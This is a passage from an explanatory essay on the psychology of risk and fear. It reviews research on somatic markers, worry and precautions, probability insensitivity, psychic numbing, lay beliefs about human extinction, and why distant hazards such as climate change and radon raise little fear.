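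Later reviews have been somewhat more favourable to the somatic marker hypothesis. *Sweating the small stuff* (Simonovic, Stupple and colleagues, 2019) combined 15 studies of healthy people playing the Iowa gambling task and found that those with stronger skin responses before drawing a card tended to do better (a correlation of 0.22). The hypothesis also requires the response to differ between bad decks and good ones, but the combined effect for this across eight studies was only 0.10. The only large effects came from two studies with 12 players each, and the researchers suspect that studies with null results are missing from the literature.

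In *Unlocking new insights into the somatic marker hypothesis with multilevel logistic models*, Duplessis-Marcotte, Caron and Marin (2025) point out a deeper problem with how researchers usually analyse the game. The hypothesis is about whether a person's bodily reaction affects their next choice, but most studies average each person's reactions over all 100 cards, then compare people. Players with strong average responses may do well just because they are paying attention. The researchers reanalysed data from 49 players card by card. When a player's skin response rose by one standard deviation above their own average, the odds that they would draw from a *risky* deck were 14% higher.

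The effect seemed to occur mainly in the first 30 draws, although its change over time was not quite statistically significant. Duplessis-Marcotte and colleagues think the response could become a useful warning once players have some idea which decks are bad. That is possible, but in the early draws the response comes just before people take the risk anyway, so it isn't protecting them at that stage.

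*Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, a 2025 review, is much more critical of Damasio's hypothesis. It describes "rather overwhelming evidence against" an important role for bodily responses in producing emotions, and treats the hypothesis as a weakened version of a nineteenth-century mistake. This objection is less of a problem for the risk-as-feelings hypothesis, which requires only that feelings affect behaviour, whether or not they do so through the body.

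Even if Damasio were right, the gambling task wouldn't show that fear generally leads to good decisions. Loewenstein and colleagues note that an experimenter could easily make the frightening decks the profitable ones, and then the fearless patients would win. They suggest something similar happens when employees keep their retirement savings in safe bonds and miss the higher long-term returns from shares.

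### Whether worry predicts precautions better than perceived risk

Health researchers have more direct evidence on ordinary precautions, because they often ask people both how likely they are to get a disease and how worried they are about it. *Psychological and psychosocial determinants of COVID‐related handwashing behaviours* (Leonard, O'Connor and colleagues, 2024), which combined surveys from the first two years of the pandemic, gives the clearest result in favour of worry. Perceived susceptibility means how likely people thought they were to catch the disease, and perceived severity means how bad they thought it would be.

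| What the surveys measured | Correlation with handwashing | Results combined |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Worry about COVID-19 | 0.38 | 4 |
| Knowledge of the disease | 0.34 | 6 |
| Anxiety about COVID-19 | 0.31 | 3 |
| Perceived risk | 0.20 | 5 |
| Perceived susceptibility | 0.04 | 5 |
| Perceived severity | 0.01 | 3 |

These figures fit the risk-as-feelings hypothesis well, but each rests on only a few results, and the results for worry varied widely. Knowledge, which isn't a feeling, was almost as strongly associated with handwashing as worry was. All the surveys measured beliefs and handwashing at the same time. Someone who washes their hands constantly may reasonably think they are unlikely to catch the virus, which would hide any tendency for people to wash more because they think they are susceptible.

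The evidence that fear drives behaviour is weaker for health behaviour in general. *Advantages of Anticipated Emotions over Anticipatory Emotions and Cognitions in Health Decisions* (Xu and Guo, 2019) compared emotions people feel now with emotions they expect to feel later, such as regret. Emotions felt now had a correlation of 0.18 with behaviour, compared with 0.48 for expected emotions. Expected emotions also predicted behaviour better than perceived risk did. These results fit poorly with the risk-as-feelings hypothesis, because even a calm person can take expected regret into account. Telling people they will regret not acting may be more effective than frightening them.

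Perceived risk does matter for some precautions. Brewer et al. (2007) reviewed vaccination studies and found that people's beliefs about the risk of disease were consistently related to whether they got vaccinated, and that this relationship was stronger than earlier reviews had suggested.

Experiments are more informative than surveys here because they can show whether changing a belief changes what people do. Paschal Sheeran and colleagues combined such experiments in *Does heightening risk appraisals change people's intentions and behavior?* (2014). Raising people's perceived risk changed both their intentions and their behaviour, according to the summary in *The interplay between cognitive and affective risks in predicting COVID-19 precautions* (Helweg-Larsen et al., 2022). But it is hard to raise perceived risk without also raising worry, so the result doesn't show that the belief alone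 caused the change.

Perceived risk may affect behaviour partly through worry. *The Role of Risk Perception in Students' COVID-19 Vaccine Uptake* describes earlier research on the H1N1 flu vaccine in which people's beliefs about the risk influenced their feelings about it. Those feelings predicted whether they intended to get vaccinated, and then whether they did. This pattern, which Loewenstein and colleagues proposed, means that a study which tests worry and perceived risk against each other will understate the effect of perceived risk, because some of that effect passes through worry.

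Overall, worry predicted handwashing during the pandemic better than perceived risk did, but there isn't good evidence that this holds for precautions in general.

### Serious risks that frighten few people

Phobias and withdrawn jokes are cases where people are more afraid than their judgement warrants. For statistical hazards, the opposite case matters more, where people are less afraid than their judgement warrants. Loewenstein and colleagues cite global warming and radon, a radioactive gas that can build up in homes. Policymakers may be convinced that these risks justify precautions, but the public may not be afraid enough to make the necessary sacrifices.

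The film experiment shows that adding fear can stop people from doing something. The evidence that a lack of fear stops people from acting on a danger they believe in is weaker, because the patients' results have other explanations and the handwashing surveys show only correlations.

In an experiment, Baba Shiv and Joel Huber had people choose between products where one had a dull drawback, such as a higher price, and the other had a worrying one, such as a computer's lack of protection against power failures. People gave more weight to the worrying drawback when they were asked to think about their feelings, but not if they were also told not to picture the products. So people who knew about a risk gave it less weight when they didn't imagine it, although losing some files is much less serious than a catastrophe.

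Thomas Cottle and Stephen Klineberg took the strongest position, that people care about delayed or uncertain consequences only as far as thinking about them produces a feeling now. That is probably too strong, since many people fit smoke alarms and pay into pensions without any noticeable dread. But these precautions are cheap, familiar or automatic. When a precaution is expensive or unpleasant, people have immediate feelings about that, and a calm judgement that the risk is serious has to compete with them. A homeowner can accept the figures on radon and still put off paying for the repairs year after year.

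Inaction can also have causes unrelated to fear. One household's sacrifices have almost no effect on the climate, so even a frightened person might reasonably decide not to make them alone.

Governments can sometimes regulate hazards that the public doesn't fear. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that cost-benefit analysis lets officials justify regulating hazards such as radon and lead in petrol, which cause harm but provoke little emotion. This approach is likely to work best for rules voters hardly notice, such as building standards. A tax that raises everyone's fuel bills is much harder to pass if most voters agree the danger is serious but aren't worried about it.

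## Why fear does not grow with probability or the number of victims

In a cost-benefit analysis, a harm counts for twice as much if it becomes twice as likely, or if it would kill twice as many people. Fear does not closely follow either number. Psychologists have mostly studied the two separately, using electric shocks and gambles for probability and charity appeals for the number of victims.

### What a mental image leaves out

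A person who imagines winning the state lottery pictures much the same thing whether the chance is one in ten thousand or one in ten million. Loewenstein and colleagues use this example to explain why emotions, which depend heavily on mental images, respond so little to probability. An image of an event doesn't show how often it happens, which would explain why knowing that crashes are rare does so little to calm nervous airline passengers. The size of an outcome does change the image, since winning $10 million looks very different from winning $10,000.

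The most direct evidence comes from experiments, mostly in the 1970s, in which people waited for a painful electric shock. The experimenters told participants how likely the shock was, then recorded their heart rate and skin conductance during a countdown. People who expected a stronger shock showed more arousal, but the stated probability made no difference unless it was zero. Loewenstein and colleagues conclude that fear may depend more on whether a harm is possible than on how likely it is, a pattern known as probability insensitivity.

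These participants were waiting for something painful that might happen to them very soon, and they had little else to think about. A person reading about a small risk spread over decades is in a very different position. Loewenstein and colleagues also claim only that probability has little effect across a broad middle range and at the extremes, not that it has none.

The evidence that worry is insensitive to probability is weaker outside experiments with electric shocks. Weber and Hsee asked people how much they would pay for various risky investments and how worried they would be while waiting for the result. Probability had a statistically significant effect on the prices but not on the worry. But the effect on prices was not very clear either (F = 4.64, against 1.69 for worry), so the study is only weak evidence that probability affects worry less than price.

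People do seem to pay extra to eliminate a risk entirely. Viscusi and Magat asked people what they would pay to make an insect spray less likely to poison them. People would pay considerably more to cut the risk from 5 in 10,000 to zero, which would let them stop worrying about the spray, than to cut it from 15 in 10,000 to 5 in 10,000, even though the second cut would prevent twice as many poisonings.

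### What people pay to avoid a shock

If fear does not depend on probability, people should pay nearly the same amount to avoid a frightening outcome, whatever its odds. Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001) tested this in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* by asking people the most they would pay to avoid either losing $20 or receiving a brief, painful shock.

| Outcome to avoid | Price at a 1% chance | Price at a 99% chance | First price as a share of the second |
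| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 | 6% |
| An electric shock | $7 | $10 | 70% |

If prices rose in proportion to probability, the last column would be 1% in both rows. People overpaid to avoid both unlikely outcomes, but by far more for the shock. They would pay more to avoid the loss of money than the shock when the chance was 99%, but when it was 1%, they would pay seven times as much to avoid the shock as to avoid the loss.

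Rottenstreich and Hsee used results like these to reinterpret prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people choose between gambles. In that theory, people multiply the value of each outcome by a decision weight instead of its probability, and the weight for a small probability is usually higher than the probability itself. Rottenstreich and Hsee argue that this pattern depends on feeling, so the weights should change less with probability when an outcome stirs more emotion. Many researchers had treated the pattern as a general fact about how people perceive chance.

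The prices may differ only because one outcome is money and the other is not, since 1% of $20 is easy to calculate but a 1% chance of a shock has no obvious dollar value. Rottenstreich and Hsee ran a fairer comparison, in which students valued either a $500 tuition discount or a $500 coupon towards a dream trip to Paris and Rome. Although both had a stated dollar value, the students were still less sensitive to probability when valuing the trip.

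Pachur and other colleagues dealt with a related problem, that a shock may simply be worse than losing $20. Makani et al. (2024) report that Swiss students first said how much they would pay to avoid drug side effects such as memory loss and diarrhoea. The researchers then used each student's prices to construct equivalent choices about money. Makani et al. list this experiment among several laboratory studies in which people made worse decisions about outcomes that stirred more feeling. Matching the prices makes it unlikely that the side effects were just worse outcomes, although the experiment still compares side effects with money.

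The best-known replication did not reproduce the original result. In the original experiment, 40 people chose between $50 and a kiss from their favourite movie star. When they imagined having only a 1% chance of getting what they chose, 70% preferred the kiss, compared with 35% when they imagined getting it for certain. *Many Labs 2* (Klein and colleagues, 2018) repeated this with 7,218 people and found that 47% preferred the kiss when it was unlikely and 51% when it was certain. The difference was tiny and in the opposite direction (a standardised effect of −0.08, compared with 0.74 in the original).

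This failure counts against the general theory, but it involved hope for a pleasant outcome, so it is weaker evidence about fear. The public replication record for *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* shows no attempt to repeat the shock prices, so it would be unwise to rely on the exact figures. The physiological experiments are separate evidence that fear of an imminent shock depends little on its odds.

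### Twenty patients or a 20% chance

The wording of a probability can matter more than its size if one wording brings a frightening image to mind. Slovic and his collaborators gave experienced clinicians another expert's estimate of a psychiatric patient's risk of violence and asked whether they would discharge him. Of the clinicians who read that 20 of every 100 patients like him would commit a violent act, 41% refused, compared with 21% of those who read that such patients had a 20% chance of committing one.

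The two estimates are equal, so the difference must come from how readers interpreted them. Follow-up studies found that the percentage mostly made readers picture one person who was unlikely to hurt anyone. The frequency made them picture violent patients, such as a man going crazy and killing someone. When readers are told that twenty of a hundred patients will do something terrible, they naturally picture the twenty. The red jelly beans probably attracted people for a similar reason.

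The refusal rate nearly doubled without any change in the risk, even though the clinicians were trained and the decision was close to their own work. This doesn't show which group decided well, since refusing to release Mr. Jones may have been the right decision or an overreaction.

Doctors can often use the frequency wording because there are many similar patients. An expert who puts the chance of a global catastrophe at 5% can't use it, because there is only one world and nobody can picture the five out of a hundred in which the catastrophe happens.

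### Why low odds do not explain weak fear

Sunstein used the term *probability neglect* for a stronger version of probability insensitivity. He argued that when an outcome arouses strong emotion, people focus on how bad it would be and disregard how unlikely it is. He worried mainly that governments might pass expensive and intrusive rules because voters are frightened of something like a terrorist attack. The shock prices don't show neglect in the strict sense, because they rose a little with probability.

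People may also neglect probabilities because nobody has mentioned any. Hogarth and Kunreuther found that people deciding whether to buy protection such as a warranty don't think about the chance of a breakdown unless someone gives them a figure. Without one, they give reasons such as peace of mind and sleeping well.

People can also react in opposite ways to unlikely harms when they buy insurance. In one experiment, people would pay more for flight insurance that covered death from "terrorist acts" than for insurance that covered death from "all possible causes", although the second policy includes terrorism. But flood insurance is hard to sell even with heavy subsidies. Loewenstein and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from how easily people can picture the harm. An attack on a plane is easy to picture, while a flood usually brings only a faint image to mind and "all possible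 causes" brings none.

A vivid harm tends to frighten people more than its odds justify, so low probability can't be the whole reason a statistical hazard raises little fear. The lack of a vivid image better explains why people stay calm about a hazard like a flood.

Some people who refuse flood insurance may have decided that a flood won't happen to them. If so, they are treating a small probability as zero, the one value that clearly mattered in the shock experiments. People may be calm about a catastrophe because they can't picture it or because they don't believe it is possible, and being unable to picture it may well encourage the disbelief. Raising someone's estimate of the chance from 1% to 10% will probably do little to their fear. Convincing someone who thought the catastrophe was impossible that it could happen might do more, and so might a story or film that helps them picture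 it.

### Feeling and calculating the value of lives

A forecast of extinction may not frighten people more than other warnings do, even though far more people would die. In *If I look at the mass I will never act* (2007), Slovic argues that people remain unmoved by the statistics of genocide, however large, because statistics are "human beings with the tears dried off". This is *psychic numbing*, the tendency of feeling to grow little, or even to fall, as the number of victims rises. Slovic concludes that the world can't rely on moral feeling to stop genocide and needs laws and institutions that force a response.

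His explanation again depends on images. *The elusive power of the individual victim* (2018) presents a model in which people find it easier to pay attention to one person in need and to picture that person's situation. A large group gives them less to picture, so they feel less and help less.

*Music, pandas, and muggers* (Hsee and Rottenstreich, 2004) describes two ways people can value something that comes in different amounts. In valuation by calculation, each increase in the amount has a fairly constant effect on value. In valuation by feeling, people react to what kind of thing it is, and the amount makes relatively little difference once there is any of it. In one experiment, people considered donating to save either one panda or four. They offered more for four than for one when dots stood for the pandas, but the number hardly mattered when they saw cute pictures instead.

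A simple formula shows how much could depend on this. It is only an illustration, and nobody has measured these values for a global catastrophe. Let N be the number of deaths and V be how bad the event seems:

V = k × N^b

Here k is a constant, and b describes how sensitive the person is to numbers. At b = 1, every death counts equally, as in valuation by calculation. At b = 0, a disaster feels equally bad whatever the death toll. The table compares a disaster that kills 10,000 people with one that kills all 8 billion. The last column multiplies the result by 1%, for the case where the smaller disaster is certain and the larger one has a 1% chance of happening.

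| b | How many times worse 8 billion deaths seem | The same at a 1% chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 800,000 | 8,000 |
| 0.5 | about 894 | about 9 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.01 |

Someone who calculates expected deaths treats a 1% chance of extinction as thousands of times worse than the certain loss of a town. If b = 0, the number of victims has no effect, so a person who still takes probability into account treats the 1% chance of extinction as a hundred times less bad than the loss of the town. A negative b would describe the most extreme form of numbing, in which a larger disaster matters less than a smaller one.

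The classic evidence for a b below 1 comes from *Insensitivity to the value of human life* (Fetherstonhaugh et al., 1997). In two studies, people judged a programme that saved a fixed number of lives to be more beneficial when fewer lives were at risk. They preferred saving 4,500 people out of 11,000 to saving 4,500 out of 250,000. Replication results are mixed. *Numbing or sensitization?* (Ziano, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) reports three attempts to replicate the first of these studies, all of which found the opposite effect.

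Even if the original effect is real, it doesn't necessarily make people calm about extinction. *Scope insensitivity* (Dickert et al., 2015) describes a model in which people give more weight to the proportion of victims saved than to the absolute number. Extinction would kill 100% of people, so if people respond to proportions, it should disturb them more than any other disaster.

### One victim or many

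The strongest claim about psychic numbing is that feeling declines as the number of victims grows. In *Compassion Fade*, Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues (2014) linked the value people placed on lives to their reported feelings and bodily responses, and suggested that compassion may begin to decline with the second endangered life. The decline reversed when they described several children as more of a single unit. But the 2018 study that sets out Slovic's model found no difference in effectiveness between charity appeals about one victim and appeals about many.

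A related claim is that people tend to give more to a specific person than to anonymous or statistical victims, which is called the identifiable victim effect. *Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2007) is the best-known demonstration. People who read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave roughly twice as much to a charity as people who read statistics about hunger in Africa. Participants whom the researchers had taught about this inconsistency gave less to identified victims and no more to statistical ones.

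Maier, Wong and Feldman (2024), in *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect*, tested the effect again and found no evidence for it. They estimated that identifying the victim explained 0.0% of the variation in people's responses, with a confidence interval whose upper limit was 0.3%.

An earlier meta-analysis had combined 41 results and found a very small average effect, a correlation of 0.05. The effect seemed reliable mainly under conditions such as an appeal showing a photograph of a single poor child who bore little responsibility for the need. Maier and colleagues reanalysed those studies and found signs that researchers had published positive results more readily than negative ones. After they corrected for this, the correlation fell to 0.002, effectively zero.

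In 2005 Tehila Kogut and Ilana Ritov reported another influential experiment, in which Israeli students were willing to give the most to save a sick child when there was only one child and they knew the child's name, age and face. In a close replication, 1,835 Americans imagined having $5 to give towards an expensive drug for either one child or eight. The number of children made no reliable difference to how much they offered, and neither did pictures and names as such.

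That result counts against the claim that one victim moves people more than many, but much less against the claim that feeling grows slowly. The Americans reported about as much distress over one dying child as over eight, as we would expect if b = 0. The amounts they offered are weaker evidence, because the question capped them at $5 and many people chose the maximum.

Real events are hard to use as evidence because they differ in more than the number of victims. After newspapers printed the photograph of Alan Kurdi, a three-year-old Syrian refugee who drowned in 2015, daily donations to a Swedish Red Cross fund for Syrian refugees rose 55-fold. *Brain imaging evidence for why we are numbed by numbers* contrasts this with the muted reaction when 700 refugees drowned in May 2016. But the photograph was on front pages around the world and the later disaster got much less coverage, so many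 people who didn't react to the 700 deaths may never have heard of them.

Nearly all of this research concerns sympathy for strangers. But a global catastrophe would also kill the person reading the warning, and parents can fear for their own children without feeling anything for eight billion strangers. So although psychic numbing may explain why adding more victims to a forecast adds little feeling, it can't explain why people who believe the forecast feel little fear for themselves.

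### Whether people think extinction is uniquely bad

The philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a war that kills nearly everyone and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because only extinction destroys the whole of humanity's future, though he expected most people to disagree.

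*The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) found that he was right about most people. Participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills 100%. Those who ranked them in that order then judged whether the difference between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third was greater. Some participants read versions with zebras as the victims, with sterilisation in place of death, or with extra information about the future. The table shows how many thought the difference between 80% and 100% was greater.

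| Version | British | American | Oxford students |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No extra information | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| The victims are zebras | 44% | 35% | not tested |
| People become sterile | 47% | 29% | not tested |
| A reminder of long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | not tested |
| Survivors' descendants enjoy a near-perfect future | 77% | 67% | 77% |

The majority answer, that the first difference is greater, follows from counting only people alive today, though it is easy to mistake for psychic numbing. In a world of 8 billion people, the first step adds 6.4 billion deaths and the second adds 1.6 billion. Parfit's answer also requires believing that it matters a great deal whether future people get to exist, which someone could reject without miscalculating.

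Schubert and colleagues think people feel so strongly for the immediate victims that they neglect the future, which is almost the reverse of numbing, and that the zebra and sterilisation versions weaken this feeling. That is plausible, but the sterilisation result was not quite statistically significant among Americans, and zebras may make people think of conservation, where they are used to caring about the survival of a species. Participants who were reminded of long-term consequences also got a strong hint, since they were told that humanity could have a long future unless everyone dies.

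Of 28 people who had chosen the reduction of existential risk as their most important cause, 24 gave Parfit's answer without any hint. Their warnings may therefore be poorly suited to a general audience, because a campaigner may stress the loss of the future as the worst part of extinction while most listeners are thinking about the deaths.

### Believing extinction is likely without putting it first

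Public belief that the danger is remote doesn't seem to be why warnings of extinction fail. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked people to estimate the chance that humanity will go extinct within about a century. The median answer was 5% in the United States and 15% in China. About three quarters of participants in each country said 1% or more.

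These figures may not reflect firm beliefs. In an earlier study that asked when extinction would happen, only 3.1% of people gave a time within 100 years. People who have not thought about the question before and are unsure what to enter on a scale from 0 to 100 may choose a small round number.

Most participants said the probability of extinction would have to be much higher before preventing it became society's very highest priority. The median answer was 30% among Americans and 40% among Chinese participants. When another group of Americans ranked eight issues, preventing extinction came sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, but ahead of transportation and car crashes. Yet 63% of Americans in the first survey agreed that it should be the very highest priority when the question mentioned no alternatives and they didn't have to choose between causes.

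Coleman and colleagues then tried to make people more sensitive to the stakes. In an experiment with 1,000 Americans, half first said how likely the death of everyone in a city of one million would have to be before preventing it became the top priority. Answering this question first cut the median threshold for extinction from 20% to 9.5%, but it did not significantly change how participants divided limited resources between preventing extinction and other issues. On a scale from −3 (strongly favour the other issue) to +3 (strongly favour preventing extinction), this half averaged 0.64 and the other half averaged 0.54.

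In the next experiment, some of the 568 participants spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to multiply the likelihood of an event by the size of its consequences. Most could do it correctly afterwards, but as with the lesson about identifiable victims, the training did not make them care more about the larger harm. Their priorities were almost the same as those of people without the training (−0.69 and −0.68). The training also reduced the median estimate of the chance of extinction from 12% to 5%.

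None of these questions measured fear, and a person can reasonably rank healthcare above extinction because they think governments know how to improve healthcare. Coleman and colleagues suggest that people's priorities may be fairly fixed, but their results give some reason to doubt this. The untrained group in the second experiment averaged −0.68, while the comparison group in the first had averaged 0.54 on the same scale only two months earlier. People in the first experiment had just read about a risk that was certain to kill everyone if it happened, and having that in mind when they answered may explain part of the difference.

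## Why delayed hazards that few have experienced raise little fear

The extinction surveys asked about the next hundred years. People may stay calm about a harm that far away even if they expect it to happen, because fear depends heavily on how soon a harm will arrive. They may also feel little fear because hardly anyone has lived through a catastrophe. Climate change was once just as remote from most people's lives. Since 1989, pollsters have asked Americans how much they worry about it, and the answers record how worry changes as a forecast harm begins to arrive.

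### How fear grows as a harm gets closer

Loewenstein and colleagues argue that fear rises as a harm approaches, even if a person's estimate of its likelihood and severity stays the same. They cite two experiments as evidence. In 1971 the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz told people that they would get a strong electric shock in 3, 6 or 12 minutes. The 12-minute group had a lower average heart rate than the other two groups, which did not differ from each other. Alan Monat ran a similar experiment in 1976 with waits of 1, 3 and 12 minutes, and found that the longer people had to wait, the lower their heart rate, skin response and reported anxiety were.

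An average over 12 minutes includes a long stretch when the shock is still some way off, so the people who waited longest may have been as frightened as everyone else by the last minute. Other researchers have tracked fear during the wait. In *Threat imminence reveals links among unfolding of anticipatory physiological response*, 50 people waited eight seconds for heat that they knew would be either painful or harmless. Their skin response was about the same in both cases for the first two seconds, but the difference then grew and was largest in the final two. *Pain Now or Later* covers a longer wait, in which about 30 people dreading a presentation became steadily more anxious, worried, stressed and afraid as it got closer, but no angrier.

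Loewenstein and colleagues think this timing is useful, because an animal that feared distant dangers as much as immediate ones wouldn't survive long in a hostile environment. They add that people with certain stress disorders tend to dwell on remote risks.

These waits lasted seconds, minutes or days. Nobody can run the same experiment over thirty years, so we can only guess that fear of a harm decades away is weaker still, though the guess is reasonable. Outside the laboratory, people's estimates of a risk may also change as the event approaches. Several studies found that people become more pessimistic just before they receive important news about themselves, so fear and judged risk may rise together.

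Unlike countdowns, forecasts also rarely come with a date. *Fear, anxiety, and the extended amygdala* reports an experiment with about 295 people, who felt more distress when they didn't know exactly when a threat would come. They were lying in a brain scanner, where an uncertain time meant that the threat could come at any second. An uncertain date in the second half of the century is less frightening because, to a reader, it mostly means that the threat won't come today.

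Even people who calculate without fear give less weight to delayed harms. Economists often assume that people discount future harms at a constant yearly rate, as in the first formula below. Experiments suggest that the second formula, called hyperbolic discounting, describes people's behavior better. A is how much a harm would count if it happened today, t is the delay in years, V is how much the delayed harm counts now, and r and k control how quickly V shrinks as the delay grows.

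Constant rate: V = A ÷ (1 + r)^t

Hyperbolic: V = A ÷ (1 + k × t)

The table shows both formulas applied to a harm that would count as 100 today. The values of r (5% a year) and k (1) are only for illustration.

| Delay | Constant rate | Hyperbolic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100 | 100 |
| 1 year | 95 | 50 |
| 5 years | 78 | 17 |
| 6 years | 75 | 14 |
| 49 years | 9.2 | 2.00 |
| 50 years | 8.7 | 1.96 |

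On the hyperbolic curve, a harm counts twice as much today as it does a year in advance, but its weight barely rises as it moves from 50 years away to 49. If fear follows a similar curve, a hazard could come closer for decades without alarming people much more. The curve doesn't explain why people respond this way, though. In *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk* (2006), Elke Weber, who co-wrote "Risk as Feelings", calls hyperbolic discounting mostly a restatement of the phenomenon and looks for the explanation in how people imagine the future.

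### Whether people picture distant events abstractly

According to construal level theory, developed by the psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman, people think about distant things in more abstract terms than near ones. A year before a friend's wedding, a guest might think about celebrating the couple's love, but the day before, about what to wear and how to get there from the hotel. The theory predicts the same for faraway places, people unlike oneself and unlikely events.

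Weber used the theory to explain why people worry so little about climate change. People think of coastal flooding in 30 or 50 years as an abstraction, whereas a hurricane due tomorrow brings concrete details to mind. Their feelings respond to those details, so they fear the hurricane but not the flooding. The costs of preventing the flooding, such as higher fuel prices, are immediate and concrete, so people have strong feelings about them.

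The first step of this explanation has replicated poorly. *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, 2025) reports tests by 78 laboratories in 27 countries and regions, with 11,775 participants. In the test of distance in time, 2,941 people imagined doing various activities either tomorrow or next year. For each activity, they chose between a concrete description of how it is done and an abstract one of why. Locking a door, for example, might be described as turning a key or as making the house secure.

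People who imagined next year chose abstract descriptions only slightly more often, by about a third of an answer out of 19. The standardised effect was 0.08, compared with 0.92 in the original 1998 experiment. The effects of distance in space (0.04) and low likelihood (0.03) were not distinguishable from zero. Distance between people had the opposite effect to the one predicted (−0.27), but this disappeared after the researchers adjusted for the abstract descriptions sounding more positive. Reliably detecting an effect as small as the one for time would take nearly 5,000 participants, whereas the typical earlier experiment had 70.

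Defenders of the theory replied in *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal* that many participants had been inattentive or were answering in a second language, and that some translations and instructions were poor. They also ran a new study, which found an effect of time. Some of their complaints are reasonable, since 17% of participants failed a comprehension check. But excluding those participants did not change the estimate for time, and Calderon and colleagues found no sign that the results depended on country or language. In *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025), another team repeated 20 randomly chosen published studies of the theory with larger samples, and 19 failed to replicate.

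However, calm about distant harms doesn't depend on this theory. *Emotion Regulation by Psychological Distance and Level of Abstraction* (2022) combined experiments on how people's feelings change when they take a more distant view of something and, separately, when they think about it more abstractly. The standardised reduction in basic emotions, which include fear, was 0.64 for distance and only 0.2 for abstract thinking. So distance does seem to reduce feeling, but probably not mainly by making people think abstractly. Much of this research concerns people reflecting on their own upsetting experiences, which is very different from reading a forecast. The true effects may also be smaller, given the record of the related experiments.

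### Whether some fears are easier to learn

Another explanation, which psychologists call preparedness, is that evolution has made people quick to fear some things and slow to fear others. Rats raised in cages show fear when they smell cat fur, even if they have never met a cat. Babies in many cultures start to fear strangers between four and nine months of age, even if no stranger has harmed them.

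Other fears need a little learning. Susan Mineka and colleagues showed cage-raised monkeys, which had no fear of snakes, a monkey from the wild reacting to a snake with terror, and the cage-raised monkeys began to fear snakes almost at once. But monkeys shown a tape in which another monkey appeared to react the same way to a flower did not learn to fear flowers. In Arne Öhman's experiments, people also learned to fear pictures of snakes and spiders more readily than pictures of flowers and mushrooms.

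Loewenstein and colleagues infer that people tend to feel little fear of dangers that evolution hasn't prepared them for, such as guns, cars, hamburgers and smoking, even when they know these things are dangerous. They suggest that, for the same reason, people may fear global warming and radon less than their own judgement of the risks warrants.

The idea has had critics for decades, among them the psychologist Richard McNally, and it doesn't explain well which modern hazards people fear. Nuclear power had the highest dread rating on Fox-Glassman and Weber's list, though reactors are too recent for people to have evolved a fear of them. Loewenstein and colleagues themselves mention public alarm over Alar, a chemical that growers used on apples, which experts considered a trivial risk. If people are prepared to fear poisoned food and invisible contamination, which could explain these cases,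 then polluted air should frighten them too, and it becomes hard to name a hazard that the theory couldn't explain after the fact.

In the monkey experiments, the animals learned to fear snakes by seeing another animal's fear, without being bitten or even meeting a snake. If people learn fear in a similar way, the reactions of those around them could affect their fear as much as any property of the hazard.

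### Floods and radon

Loewenstein and colleagues cite studies in which people who had been through a flood or an earthquake, or knew somebody who had, were much more likely to buy insurance. Howard Kunreuther and colleagues found in 1978 that a difference remained even after they accounted for how likely people thought another disaster was. This suggests that experience does more than teach people that disasters are more common than they had thought. An obvious possibility is that it also makes them worry more.

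Another possible explanation is that people who know flood victims often live near water themselves, and a survey question about expectations won't capture everything they know about their own street. Neil Weinstein also reviewed research on experience and precautions and found that the effects of experience vary by hazard. Being a victim can make people worry more and protect themselves better, but it can also convince them that they have no control over what happens, so they may do less.

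Radon is a harder case, because people who live with it don't learn from experience that it is dangerous. It has no colour or smell, and the lung cancer it can cause takes years to develop, by which time a patient can't tell that radon was responsible. The only warning a household can get is a number from a test. People fear nuclear power far more, though radiation is the danger in both cases. Radon seeps out of the ground, so there is no accident to picture and no company or government to blame.

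So experiencing a flood, or knowing someone who has, can raise people's fear of floods when it is too low, but experience can't do the same for radon. It wasn't obvious in advance whether climate change would be more like floods or radon in this respect.

### Weber's argument about climate change

Weber's 2006 article explains, in the words of its subtitle, "why global warming does not scare us (yet)". It makes three claims:

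1. Worry drives action, as in the risk-as-feelings hypothesis, and people who aren't alarmed don't take precautions.
2. Experience creates worry more effectively than statistics do. Most people in 2006 had not noticed any serious harm from global warming, so they knew about it mainly through other people's descriptions.
3. The worry people feel has little to do with the actual size of a risk. It depends on features such as dread and lack of control.

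Weber combined these claims to explain why climate scientists worried more than the public. Some had seen the effects of climate change in the Arctic or on Pacific islands. Scientists also had better information than the public, and their training had taught them to trust models and data.

Weber argued that global warming lacked the features that cause dread, at least when people thought of it as a gradual change in temperature and rainfall. Such changes sounded familiar and controllable, since a person could always "move from Miami to Vancouver". Only sudden, catastrophic change seemed likely to provoke a gut reaction.

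A doctoral student of Weber's later tested this by adding climate change and several kinds of extreme weather to the classic survey of hazards. *Seeing Is Believing* (Weber, 2020) reports that climate change scored far below the average hazard for dread, and calling it "global warming" made no difference. Extreme weather and natural disasters scored high. This is good support for the third claim, because people in the same survey dreaded storms much more than the process that makes them worse.

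People who learn about a rare event from experience usually give it less weight than people who read its probability, until it happens to them. So experience doesn't always make people more worried than statistics do. A long run of summers without a disaster, for example, reassures people.

Weber predicted that the public's lack of worry about global warming would be "ultimately self-corrective". Growing evidence of harm in people's own lives would be extremely effective in teaching them to worry, though the lesson might come too late. She added in a footnote that a hurricane or a coastal flood would raise worry about global warming only if the public believed that global warming had caused it.

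### What has happened to worry since 2006

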